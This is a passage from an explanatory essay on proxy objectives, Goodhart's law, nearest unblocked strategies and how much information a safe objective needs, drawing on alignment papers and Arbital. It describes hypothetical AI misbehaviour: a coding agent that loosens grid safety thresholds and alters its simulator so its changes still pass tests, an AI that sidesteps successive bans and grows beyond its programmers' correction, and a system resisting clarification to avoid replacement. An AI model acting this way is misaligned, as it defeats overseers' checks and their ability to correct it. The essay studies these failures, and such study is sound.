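| Harm omitted | r = 0.8 | 2.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm omitted | r = 1 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Harm counted | q = 0 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Harm counted | q = 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.24 | 1.66 |
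| Harm counted | q = 0.8 | 1.47 | −0.68 | 2.14 |
| Harm counted | q = 1 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 2.51 |

Better prediction raises the harm from 0.50 to 1.25 in the first system and lowers it from 1.25 to −1.25 in the second. The fourth and fifth rows are identical because a system that ignores the harm chooses the same plan as one that counts it but has no information about it beyond what *g* provides. Their plans differ only when prediction improves further.

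Comparing more plans has a similar effect to predicting more accurately. If the first system predicts *g* perfectly, its expected harm is 0.77 when it compares 10 plans and 1.62 when it compares 1,000.

Better prediction increases the omitted harm only if ρ is positive. If ρ is zero, the harm stays at its average however well the system predicts. If ρ is negative, better prediction reduces the harm, as it does when the safer route is also the quicker one.

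People may still gain even when the harm grows. Suppose they would give up *w* units of task value to avoid one unit of harm. The first system's choice is then worth r × m(n) × (1 − wρ) to them, which is negative only if *w* is greater than 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, the break-even weight is 2. People who weigh harm and task value equally therefore gain more from the system as its predictions improve. For people who give harm a weight of 3, the value of the choice falls from −0.50 to −1.25 as *r* rises from 0.4 to 1.

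So Premise 2 can be true of a system that people are right to use. The model also doesn't include a case that worries safety researchers, in which a proxy works well at first and then turns bad. If *w* is above 1/ρ, the proxy is negatively correlated with what people want from the start, and if *w* is below 1/ρ, the proxy stays useful at any level of accuracy. A reversal requires something the model leaves out.

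Giving the harm too little weight does less damage here than it did with the single vase, where any weight below 2.5 left the robot's choice unchanged. With many plans to choose from, a small weight can change the choice when the best plans have similar values of *g*. With perfect predictions, a system that maximizes *g* − 0.25*h* has an expected harm of 0.70 instead of 1.25, and at a weight of 0.5 the expected harm is 0.

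*An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) analyses a similar model of business decisions. In it, an AI picks the strategy with the highest apparent return, but some strategies are unethical and may later bring fines or boycotts that the AI's objective ignores. As an example, the paper cites a newspaper report that British car insurers quoted higher premiums to a fictitious "Mohammed Smith" than to a "John Smith" with otherwise identical details.

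"An unethical optimization principle" measures how much a search for the highest risk-adjusted return multiplies the odds of choosing an unethical strategy, compared with picking one at random. If 5% of the strategies are unethical and the search multiplies the odds by 10, the chance of choosing an unethical one is about 35%. When returns follow a normal distribution and unethical strategies have a slightly higher average return or a slightly wider spread, that chance approaches 100% as the number of strategies grows.

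Their result assumes that ethical and unethical strategies have similar true returns after penalties, so the unethical ones must look better beforehand. This is much like assuming a positive ρ. The assumption is plausible for pricing that exploits customers, but it would be wrong for misconduct that is unprofitable even before anyone notices.

### Shared resources and the things a proxy leaves out

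Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the most general reason to expect ρ to be positive, which is that most good things compete for the same resources. They describe the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. A constraint limits how much of everything the world can hold at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. People give a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot moves the world step by step towards the highest proxy score. The robot makes no prediction errors, so any loss comes from the objective.

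The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is very hard, so the designers give the system a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality.

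Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the system begins with a random ranking that happens to be good for diversity and well-being. These illustrative numbers show what happens next.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

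The proxy rises throughout, so a team that watched only the proxy would see steady success, but the true total rises and then falls below where it began. Early on, a small loss of diversity makes room for a larger gain in revenue. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the limit, and lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. Later, the same gain in revenue requires a larger loss of diversity. Raising revenue from 6 to 7 uses 13 units, and to free them the system has to cut diversity from 4 to about 1.7. The statistical model lacked this curvature, which makes each further gain in revenue take more diversity than the last.

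Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalizes the last row. If the robot's optimization settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the robot could slightly reduce one that was above its minimum, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so it would not have settled.

Their second theorem gives conditions for unlimited loss. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least that much to people is *compact*. If we ignore the lower bounds, this roughly means that a big enough change in any direction either breaks the constraint or takes utility below that level. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that some missing attribute can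 fall low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this doesn't happen.

The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this proviso about how low an attribute can fall makes the theorem weaker than it looks, because in many cases "the lower bound rescues us". Suppose the recommender starts from a wasteful state in which all four attributes are 3, for a total of 12. Optimizing the proxy still drives diversity and well-being to zero, but the final total is 14.1, so people are better off than before. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

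Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The condition seems more realistic, since it requires only that something unmeasured matters a great deal. It is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) doesn't meet it, because a state with no well-being and the other three attributes at 5.77 has a total of 17.3, which is higher than today's 16. Optimizing the proxy still leads to a worse state than today's, because it drives both of the missing attributes to zero.

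Both versions of the model keep the constraint fixed, but better prediction often lets people do more with the same resources. If a smarter recommender raised the limit from 100 to 200, it would end at (10, 10, 0, 0) with a total of 20, which is better than the 16 it started with but well short of the 28.3 that a complete objective would reach. Whether people lose outright therefore depends on how the resources that better prediction creates compare with those the proxy takes from everything else.

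Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found a way to keep the early gains. People can give the robot a proxy made of the attributes they currently value most per unit of resource, and replace it as conditions change. Each proxy then improves true utility, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. Neth points out that this requires measuring the attributes that people left out because they were hard to measure.

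### Neglect is not the same as damage

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts their result to an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators can see. Wang and Huang proved that the agent puts less effort into the unseen dimensions than its designers would want, unless its behaviour doesn't respond to the evaluation at all.

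Suppose a coding agent has 100 hours to split between speed, which tests measure, and readability, which they don't. Quality in each grows with the square root of the hours spent, and the designers want the highest total quality. If the agent gives equal weight to the test score and to that total, it spends 80 hours on speed and 20 on readability, while the designers would want 50 on each.

But if a more capable agent has the equivalent of 200 hours, readability gets 40, so it improves even though the allocation is still distorted. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent can fail to produce something good, but it can't use up what already exists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can, because it can turn existing diversity and well-being into revenue. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for systems that can use up what people already have, such as clean water, savings or trust.

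Wang and Huang argue that the part of quality that evaluators don't check grows with capability. Each tool an agent uses can fail on its own, and each pair of tools can interact badly. If every pair matters, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 dimensions of quality, and an agent with 20 has at least 210. Evaluators whose spending grows more slowly than the number of pairs will check a shrinking share of them. This argument depends on most interactions being separate problems, but a single test of the final result may catch many of them at once.

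Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two imagined robots. The first is a humanoid controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent, knows its environment perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images. It would do everything in its power to make the world produce the highest-scoring images, and a world rearranged for that purpose would probably suit people badly. Adding knowledge without adding information about what people want makes the outcome much worse.

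Their more down-to-earth example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective combines the number of outages with performance on simulated tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent is competent enough to get these changes accepted, which a clumsy agent would struggle to do, and they raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

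Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a highly capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its proxy carries an enormous amount of information about people's preferences. The main assumption is that good outcomes are rare and scattered, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals little about others. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the required information stays very large. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law, which states that even with very little information about preferences, some proxy does better than an uninformed policy if the agent optimizes it gently enough. The proof guarantees that such a proxy and degree of restraint exist, but doesn't provide a way to find them.

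### Goodhart's law in four forms

The recommender's failure is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. The law now usually means that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. Better prediction affects them differently, because some are partly mistakes about the world and others arise from treating the proxy as the goal.

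In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Picking the option with the highest score favours options with lucky noise as well as good ones. If the goal and the noise have the same variance, an option that scores 4 on the proxy is worth 2 on average, though it is still the best choice available. Better prediction reduces this shortfall when the noise comes from forecasting errors, which is why task value in the statistical model rises with *r*. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no inexact measure escapes the problem completely.

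In the *extremal* form, pursuing a high proxy score moves the world into states where the proxy's old relationship to the true goal no longer holds. The recommender's proxy and true total rise together from its starting point to (5, 5, 5, 5), so a designer with data only from that range would reasonably conclude that revenue and engagement quality track everything that matters. Sometimes the relationship was always more complicated than the designer assumed, and sometimes it changes at a boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Better prediction usually makes extremal failures worse, because it helps the system reach unfamiliar states with high scores. But it reduces the harm if it warns people before the system gets there and they change the proxy.

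A better world model can reduce or increase harm from the *causal* form. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may forget that a large number of windmills slows the wind. A better world model fixes this error about cause and effect. But a teacher can also raise students' grades by editing the records. If a system's objective is the grades themselves, a better causal model lets it predict that editing the records is easier than teaching.

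*Adversarial* failures involve someone else with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Better prediction would help the officials design a better reward, but it would also help breeders collect more reward money by anticipating how the officials count cobras. The outcome depends on whose predictions improve faster. When people train an AI system on their own judgements of its work, the system is in the breeders' position, and it may well get better at predicting the judges faster than they get better at predicting it.

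Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, used the name *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of Goodhart's law and the effect behind model exploitation, in which a search favours the plans it overrates. The effect is strongest where estimates are least reliable. Suppose a system is choosing among ten plans. Five are worth 10, and its estimates of them are typically off by 2. The other five are worth −20, and its estimates of them are typically off by 100. None of the estimates is biased, but the system's highest-rated plan is a bad one about 90% of the time.

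More evidence would correct those estimates, but Yudkowsky worries about errors in how people defined the objective. A system that searches for the highest score will tend to find outcomes that the definition overrates, even without any wish to cheat, and a more capable system searches more outcomes.

The curse isn't universal. In the regressional form, the option with the highest score is still the best bet. The link between the goal and the proxy also needn't work in both directions. Making people happy would produce more smiles, but maximizing smiles might fill the world with tiny pictures of smiling faces and make nobody happy. Yudkowsky left open exactly when the curse applies, but the answer depends largely on how big the proxy's errors can get.

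### When rare, huge errors wipe out the gain

Suppose each plan's true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right for 999 plans in 1,000. For the other 1 in 1,000, the proxy adds an error between 100 and 10,000. A system picks the plan with the highest proxy score. The table shows the average true value of the plan it picks.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one has an error | Average true value of the choice |
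|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

Searching more plans helps up to about 100. Beyond that, the system increasingly chooses plans because of errors in how they are scored, and their true value is no higher than that of a plan picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error, and model optimization by keeping only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises without limit, the result depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. If the tail is heavy, so that huge errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the kept outcomes falls back to what it was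 with no optimization. If the error's tail is lighter than that of an exponential distribution, and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

The reason lies in the cheapest way to get a very high score. When both parts follow a normal distribution, one extreme value is so improbable that a high total most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. With a heavy-tailed error, a single enormous error is a much likelier explanation. (The authors use "catastrophic" in a narrow sense here. The gains disappear, but people end up no worse off than before the optimization.)

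Limiting how far training moves a system doesn't reliably prevent this. Developers often penalize a policy for its *KL divergence* from the starting policy, a measure of how differently the two behave. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain exploit once in a million attempts, and the exploit earns 10,000 points through an error in the proxy. A new policy that produces it once in a thousand attempts raises the average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. A policy that always takes an action the starting policy took half the time has a KL divergence of 0.69. Kwa and colleagues proved that when proxy scores have a heavy tail, some policies have arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

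They then checked whether real reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, have heavy tails. They sampled scores from two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, using random text and text from a chatbot. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found some, but the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that making it do so 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts. A reward based on money or on the number of users reached might have much heavier tails.

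Heavy tails have the opposite effect in Beale and colleagues' model, where they keep an unethical choice from becoming nearly certain. Ethical and unethical strategies both have occasional huge apparent returns in that model, so luck decides which strategy ranks first, and a small built-in advantage for the unethical ones matters less. Kwa and colleagues put the heavy tail in the error alone. The effect of heavy tails depends on whether extreme scores come more often from the thing people want or from the proxy's mistakes.

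The guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate this. Suppose the proxy is perfectly accurate about very good and very bad plans and makes normally distributed errors only about mediocre ones. If those errors vary more than the true values do, strong selection leads to mediocre plans with large errors, however many excellent plans exist. Selection would lead to better plans if the proxy made the same normally distributed errors about every plan.

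When the proxy's error depends on the goal, optimizing the proxy can also leave the goal lower than where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the proxy further doesn't help the goal and *strong* when it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this analysis to errors that depend on the goal. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, they call the outcome benign. The goal keeps rising, although the proxy becomes less and less useful for telling which of the highest-scoring options is better. In their second example, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, so optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

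Competition for resources can produce roughly this pattern, in which the proxy's error is largest where the true goal is least satisfied. The recommender's proxy overstates how good the world is most when the system has sacrificed diversity and well-being to increase revenue. Normal distributions don't prevent the resulting harm if the competition is severe enough. In the statistical model, every quantity is light-tailed, yet people who give harm a weight above 1/ρ are worse off the harder the system searches.

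Kwa and colleagues note that designers can prevent the collapse from heavy-tailed errors by capping the proxy, so that no single error can raise it much. But capping is a drawback when extreme outcomes are real, as in financial markets, where returns are heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

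## Why forbidding each bad plan does not keep up

People who notice that an objective leaves something out can forbid the harmful plan instead of rewriting the objective. If Robot B keeps endangering the vase, its owner can ban the direct route, which solves the problem if the room has only two routes. Bans work less well on a system with thousands of plans, because its next choice is often very similar to the one people just banned. AI safety researchers call this next choice the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the permitted plan most similar to the forbidden one.

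### Six bans and a seventh plan

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page from a wiki of early writing on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose objective is human happiness. At first the AI organizes files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages the programmers to give it more computing power. Its understanding of the world improves, and it starts to consider plans it could not have come up with before.

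| Round | What the AI plans | What the programmers then forbid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin, at a penalty of 100 points |
| 2 | Give people cocaine | Every drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| 3 | Develop a new happiness drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| 4 | Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
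| 5 | Pay people to give others heroin | Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| 6 | Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the sixth ban, the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. It keeps getting more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it finds a way to make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and plans to look after the twitching bodies so that they stay happy.

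Each ban stopped the plan that prompted it. But the programmers wrote each one for plans the AI could already find, and better prediction kept letting it find new ones. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes the general pattern, in which the option that scores best on an objective can be good when a system has few options and bad when it has more, even though the system decides in the same way.

The story assumes favorable conditions for the programmers. They see each plan before the AI carries it out, the AI doesn't deceive them, and for six rounds it lets them edit its objective. Arbital acknowledges that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking every new kind of plan with its users, but advises against relying on that.

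### When a ban is enough

According to Arbital, the problem is likely to recur when three conditions hold, one of which is that the system searches for whatever leads to its goal. If people block one way of reaching the goal, a similar way will often share the property that made the first attractive.

The domain also has to be rich, with so many similar plans that nobody can be sure of having described them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a designer who wants a program to stay out of the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none plays the same role. Robot B's room isn't rich either, so one ban is enough there.

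Finally, the system must lack a complete statement of what people value. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list all the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of which final positions are wins, so nobody has to keep patching its standard for good play. By contrast, if a crude early program keeps making bad queen moves to the right edge of the board and its programmers forbid them, it may well start moving the queen to the left edge instead.

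This last condition explains why "do it, but not in any weird, worthless way" is a harder instruction than it sounds. Arbital's comparison is the word "poisonous", which is simple for people to use although the set of molecules it covers is extremely complicated. "Worthless" is similarly complicated. An AI that had learned everything the word covers would need only the one instruction. Otherwise, its programmers would have to ban every case they could think of.

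Similarly, when a legislature outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a closely related one that technically complies with the new law. Arbital concedes that people are poor analogies for algorithms, but takes this behaviour as evidence that the argument applies to at least some real agents.

An early case is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. A comment on the essay *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes his account of it. The rules made each fleet keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. The tournament directors responded by slowing the exchange from 1982. By Lenat's account, the rule changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated".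 In one new loophole, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. This is a single case, told by the program's creator, but it meets all three of Arbital's conditions. The directors knew what a proper sea battle looked like but could not write it down in full.

Paul Christiano agreed with the argument about nearest unblocked strategies but doubted that it mattered much. In a comment on Arbital's page, he wrote that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes something and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that looks "totally doomed". He read the argument as a reason to avoid systems with explicitly written goals. The page's author replied that the disagreement was probably about whether advanced systems of any design would end up choosing the highest-scoring option from a rich set, and bet that they would. If Christiano is right,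 the nearest unblocked strategy is a problem for a kind of system that people won't build.

### How many bans it takes

In the statistical model with normally distributed task value and harm, bans quickly become less effective. The correlation between task value and harm is 0.5, and the system predicts task value perfectly but gives harm no weight. Suppose people ban its top-ranked plan, then the next, and so on until they have banned ten.

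| Plans compared | Expected harm, no bans | Expected harm, ten bans | Bans needed to halve the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.15 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.54 | about 270 |

Banning the system's ten best-scoring plans removes half of the harm when it compares 100 plans and about a fifth when it compares 10,000. With more plans, the eleventh-best is nearly as extreme as the best, so banning the ten above it changes little. Each tenfold increase in the number of plans compared requires about five times as many bans to remove the same share of the harm.

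Overseers who could foresee harm would ban only harmful plans and stop when the system proposed a harmless one. They would rarely get to stop early, because the system's top-ranked plan does less harm than the average plan about 8% of the time with 100 plans to choose from, and about 3% with 1,000.

The model also overstates how well bans work, because it treats plans as unrelated, while the happiness AI's plans came in groups of similar ones. If there are 100 different ideas, each in ten nearly identical versions, ten bans remove only the best idea, and the expected harm falls from 1.25 to 1.07. Bans also reduce the task value along with the harm. With 100 plans, ten bans halve both, so in this model they help only people who give harm more than twice the weight of task value.

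### Listing what is allowed

Arbital proposes letting a system choose only from kinds of plans that people have approved, instead of from every plan they haven't banned. Unlike a list of banned plans, the approved list doesn't have to grow as the system discovers more. In the statistical model, if people approve ten plans without checking them for harm, the expected harm is 0.77 however many other plans the system could have found. Checking the ten for harm first lowers it. Restricting the choice also reduces task value, which is 1.54 for the best of ten plans and 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

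A list of individually permitted plans is too rigid for most work, so the list has to permit categories instead, and somebody has to decide where each category ends. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives a numerical example. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", which would include 1,000,001. A *conservative* rule that also fits is "all odd numbers between 3 and 19". A conservative rule for smiling faces might limit an AI to smiles on human heads and exclude tiny molecular ones.

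The same preference can apply to methods. According to Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a conservative planner asked for a burrito would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them, because people usually make burritos that way. It would avoid building nanomachinery to assemble one, even though that burrito might satisfy the request just as well.

Permitted lists may stop working as systems become more capable. *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting* proposes letting a robot cause a few approved effects and penalizing it for all others. Its author expects the method to contribute to safety in the short to medium term but is "skeptical of its robustness to scale". One reader took this to mean that it would help with housecleaning robots but stop helping somewhere short of superintelligence. A sufficiently inventive system can presumably find harmful ways to combine approved steps,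 as Eurisko found a use for a permitted exchange of ships.

Current systems don't always assume that an action is forbidden when nobody has mentioned it, either. OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6 Sol could assume it may do anything nobody has explicitly forbidden, whatever its users intended.

### Learning from past bans

A person told not to break a white vase doesn't go on to break a blue one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, asks whether a machine could generalize in the same way. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, and when that is forbidden too, a red one, and so on. Armstrong suggested giving the robot all these prohibitions as examples and having it learn what they have in common. More ambitiously, a robot told not to break vases,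 vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings or obey drunk people might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children.

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) proposed replacing the instruction "avoid X" with the fact "I am telling you to avoid X", which the system treats as evidence about what else to avoid. The objective then combines a best guess at what people want with an estimate of how far off that guess may be.

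His example is a robot crossing a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point for each turn and 100 for running over a baby. With only those penalties, it steers round the baby and crushes the vases. The robot could instead treat the baby as one example of things that matter, and estimate from earlier cases that people value about one in six unfamiliar objects, each at a tenth of the value of a baby. Running over an unknown object then has an expected penalty of 10/6, or about 1.7 points. The robot's best route takes nine turns and crushes two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6) = −12.3. It would crush more of them if it assigned them no value.

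People may also underestimate how many things they care about. In Armstrong's continuation, they value one object in three, but first say one in twelve, then one in nine, and finally one in six. Because the corrections always go up, the robot raises its own estimate straight to one in three. With that estimate, it takes a route that risks only one object. A higher estimate would make it take the longest and safest route.

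The proposal depends mostly on the robot's inference. The robot can extend the sequence one in twelve, one in nine, one in six to one in three, but it cannot tell from the sequence where to stop. More generally, the proposal assumes that the system generalizes from prohibitions much as people do. One reader of the earlier essay argued that neural networks already tend towards broad rules, since "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another pointed out that the simplest rule is sometimes wrong. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "make people press the button" fits the evidence at least as well as any rule its designers had in mind.

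*Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 essay, argues that current AI systems still lack this ability. It describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 was told the old story of Diogenes holding up a plucked chicken to mock a definition of man, but the prompt called the chicken a small, pale, stupid fellow. The model concluded that the fellow was human and did not raise the possibility that it was a chicken. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one prompt with a deliberately misleading description, and many people might have made the same mistake.

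Armstrong's proposal also needs a model rich enough to represent kinds of value that nobody has thought of yet, and he left open whether some human uncertainty might not fit any such model. It works only if the system gives weight to the reason for a ban. A system with a fixed objective would treat the owner's anger about the vase as a fact about the world, without revising its objective.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that a system whose objective stays permanently vague would spend resources on things people might value but don't. It could also resist attempts to clarify its objective, because a clearer one would give people a reason to replace the system. It would be safe only if people could still correct it or switch it off, and then most of the safety would come from that ability. Armstrong accepted that the vagueness would never fully go away, but he defended it as a known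 loss worth accepting to avoid the likely failure of maximizing a wrong objective. He had claimed less for learning from examples in an older essay, *Emergency learning*. There he expected it to work better for keeping an AI from extreme actions than for guiding it through extreme situations, because people can supply many examples of an AI not taking over the world and hardly any of one running it well.

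### How much an objective has to contain

Programmers can usually patch an objective against a particular failure once they know about it. Marklund and colleagues make this point in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), then try to measure how much patching would be enough if it all had to be done in advance.

In the paper's model, an agent chooses a policy, which leads to an outcome. A true reward function, which never exceeds 1, measures how good each outcome is for people. The agent knows exactly which outcome each policy leads to, and it maximizes a proxy reward that its designer wrote without that knowledge. The model has two reference points for performance. One is the best policy chosen without knowing the outcomes, which usually does little. The other is an all-knowing agent with an arbitrary objective, which performs much worse in the environments the paper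 covers.

Theorem 1 says how much information about the true rewards a proxy must carry to keep a fully informed agent above some level *s*, which the designer regards as safe. The answer depends on two other quantities. One is *b*, the average reward when the agent's objective is arbitrary, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The other is *p*, the attainability of outcomes, meaning the chance that an agent trying to bring about a particular outcome could do it, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. If outcomes differ in attainability, *p* is the highest value. Then

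bits required ≥ (1/p) × D,

where D = s × log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)).

If the safety level is 0.5, the arbitrary-objective level is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million, then D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33. Dividing D by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

D is the number of bits needed to point to one acceptable outcome, and 1/*p* is the number of times the designer has to supply them. Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case by sorting all outcomes at random into 1/*p* groups, only one of which the agent will be able to reach. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to pick out a good outcome in every group. The proxy is like a restaurant guide for a traveller who will arrive in one of a million towns, where one restaurant in a hundred is good. A guide that is right in every town needs about 6.6 bits per town,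 and one that is right half the time needs at least 2.3.

The 2.3 million bits are a small amount of data, about 290 kilobytes, less than the text of a typical novel. But they have to be information about what people want. A person who says which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on such comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. The requirement depends far more on how hard outcomes are to attain than on anything else. It would rise to about 5.6 million bits if arbitrary objectives led to results a hundred times worse, and to 2.3 billion if outcomes were a thousand times harder to attain.

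Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for their example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. An outcome there is the agent's whole future stream of observations, including user requests, incoming data and logs, and writing out one stream might take terabytes. Any particular stream is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of them, which is far too much to write out.

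The estimate of terabytes for each stream may be too high, though, because D depends on how rare good streams are among those an arbitrary objective would produce. A stream's length affects D only by changing that rarity. If one stream in a million were good, D would be about 9 bits.

### Assumptions behind the theorem

Theorem 1 requires rewards to be independent across outcomes. This excludes useful general rules, such as a restaurant guide's advice to "go where the locals queue". Real preferences have many such regularities. For example, someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday.

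Theorem 2 partly relaxes the assumption. Outcomes fall into known groups, all outcomes within a group are equally good, and the groups remain independent of one another. The formula stays the same except that *p* becomes the chance that the agent can reach the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping hardly helps. If similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances, an agent that can't reach one member of a group can't reach the others either, so the group is no easier to reach than its members.

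That argument is convincing for small groups of nearly identical outcomes but much less so for broad ones. An agent might fail to produce one exact stream of logs and still easily produce some stream in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. If the most attainable group is within reach half the time, the bound in the worked case drops from 2.3 million bits to less than 5. With a bound that low, the theorem no longer shows that a short objective would be dangerous, though the objective could still be unsafe. The dispute therefore depends on whether the outcomes people like form a few large, reachable groups or a great many small ones. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

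The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what the environment makes possible. A later paper by the same three researchers gives reasons to doubt this. People have long arranged the world to suit themselves, and humans want oxygen because they evolved where there was oxygen.

The theorem is also limited to objectives that are *consequentialist*, meaning they rank only outcomes, and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. It doesn't cover a list of permitted actions or an objective that changes as the agent works. Marklund and colleagues describe three ways such changes could make the designer's task easier: the designer can react to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the agent can learn what people want from the environment itself. The theorem also doesn't cover many deployed models, because developers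 stop training them early and then freeze their parameters, so the models don't explicitly maximize anything when people use them. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models behave as if they were maximizing something.

### Why a little optimization can still help

Theorem 3 is Goldilocks' law, by which a suitably restrained agent with a barely informative proxy can beat the best policy chosen in ignorance.

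The restrained agent starts from an even mixture of the policies that tie for best when it is ignorant. It then shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, subject to a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting mixture. For a pressure λ, it multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × proxy score) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The proof builds a proxy by scaling down the true reward and adding random noise. The noise pushes the agent in random directions that cancel on average, and the faint signal always pushes the right way. When λ is close to zero, true reward therefore rises with λ at a rate of

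k × (variance of true reward among the starting policies),

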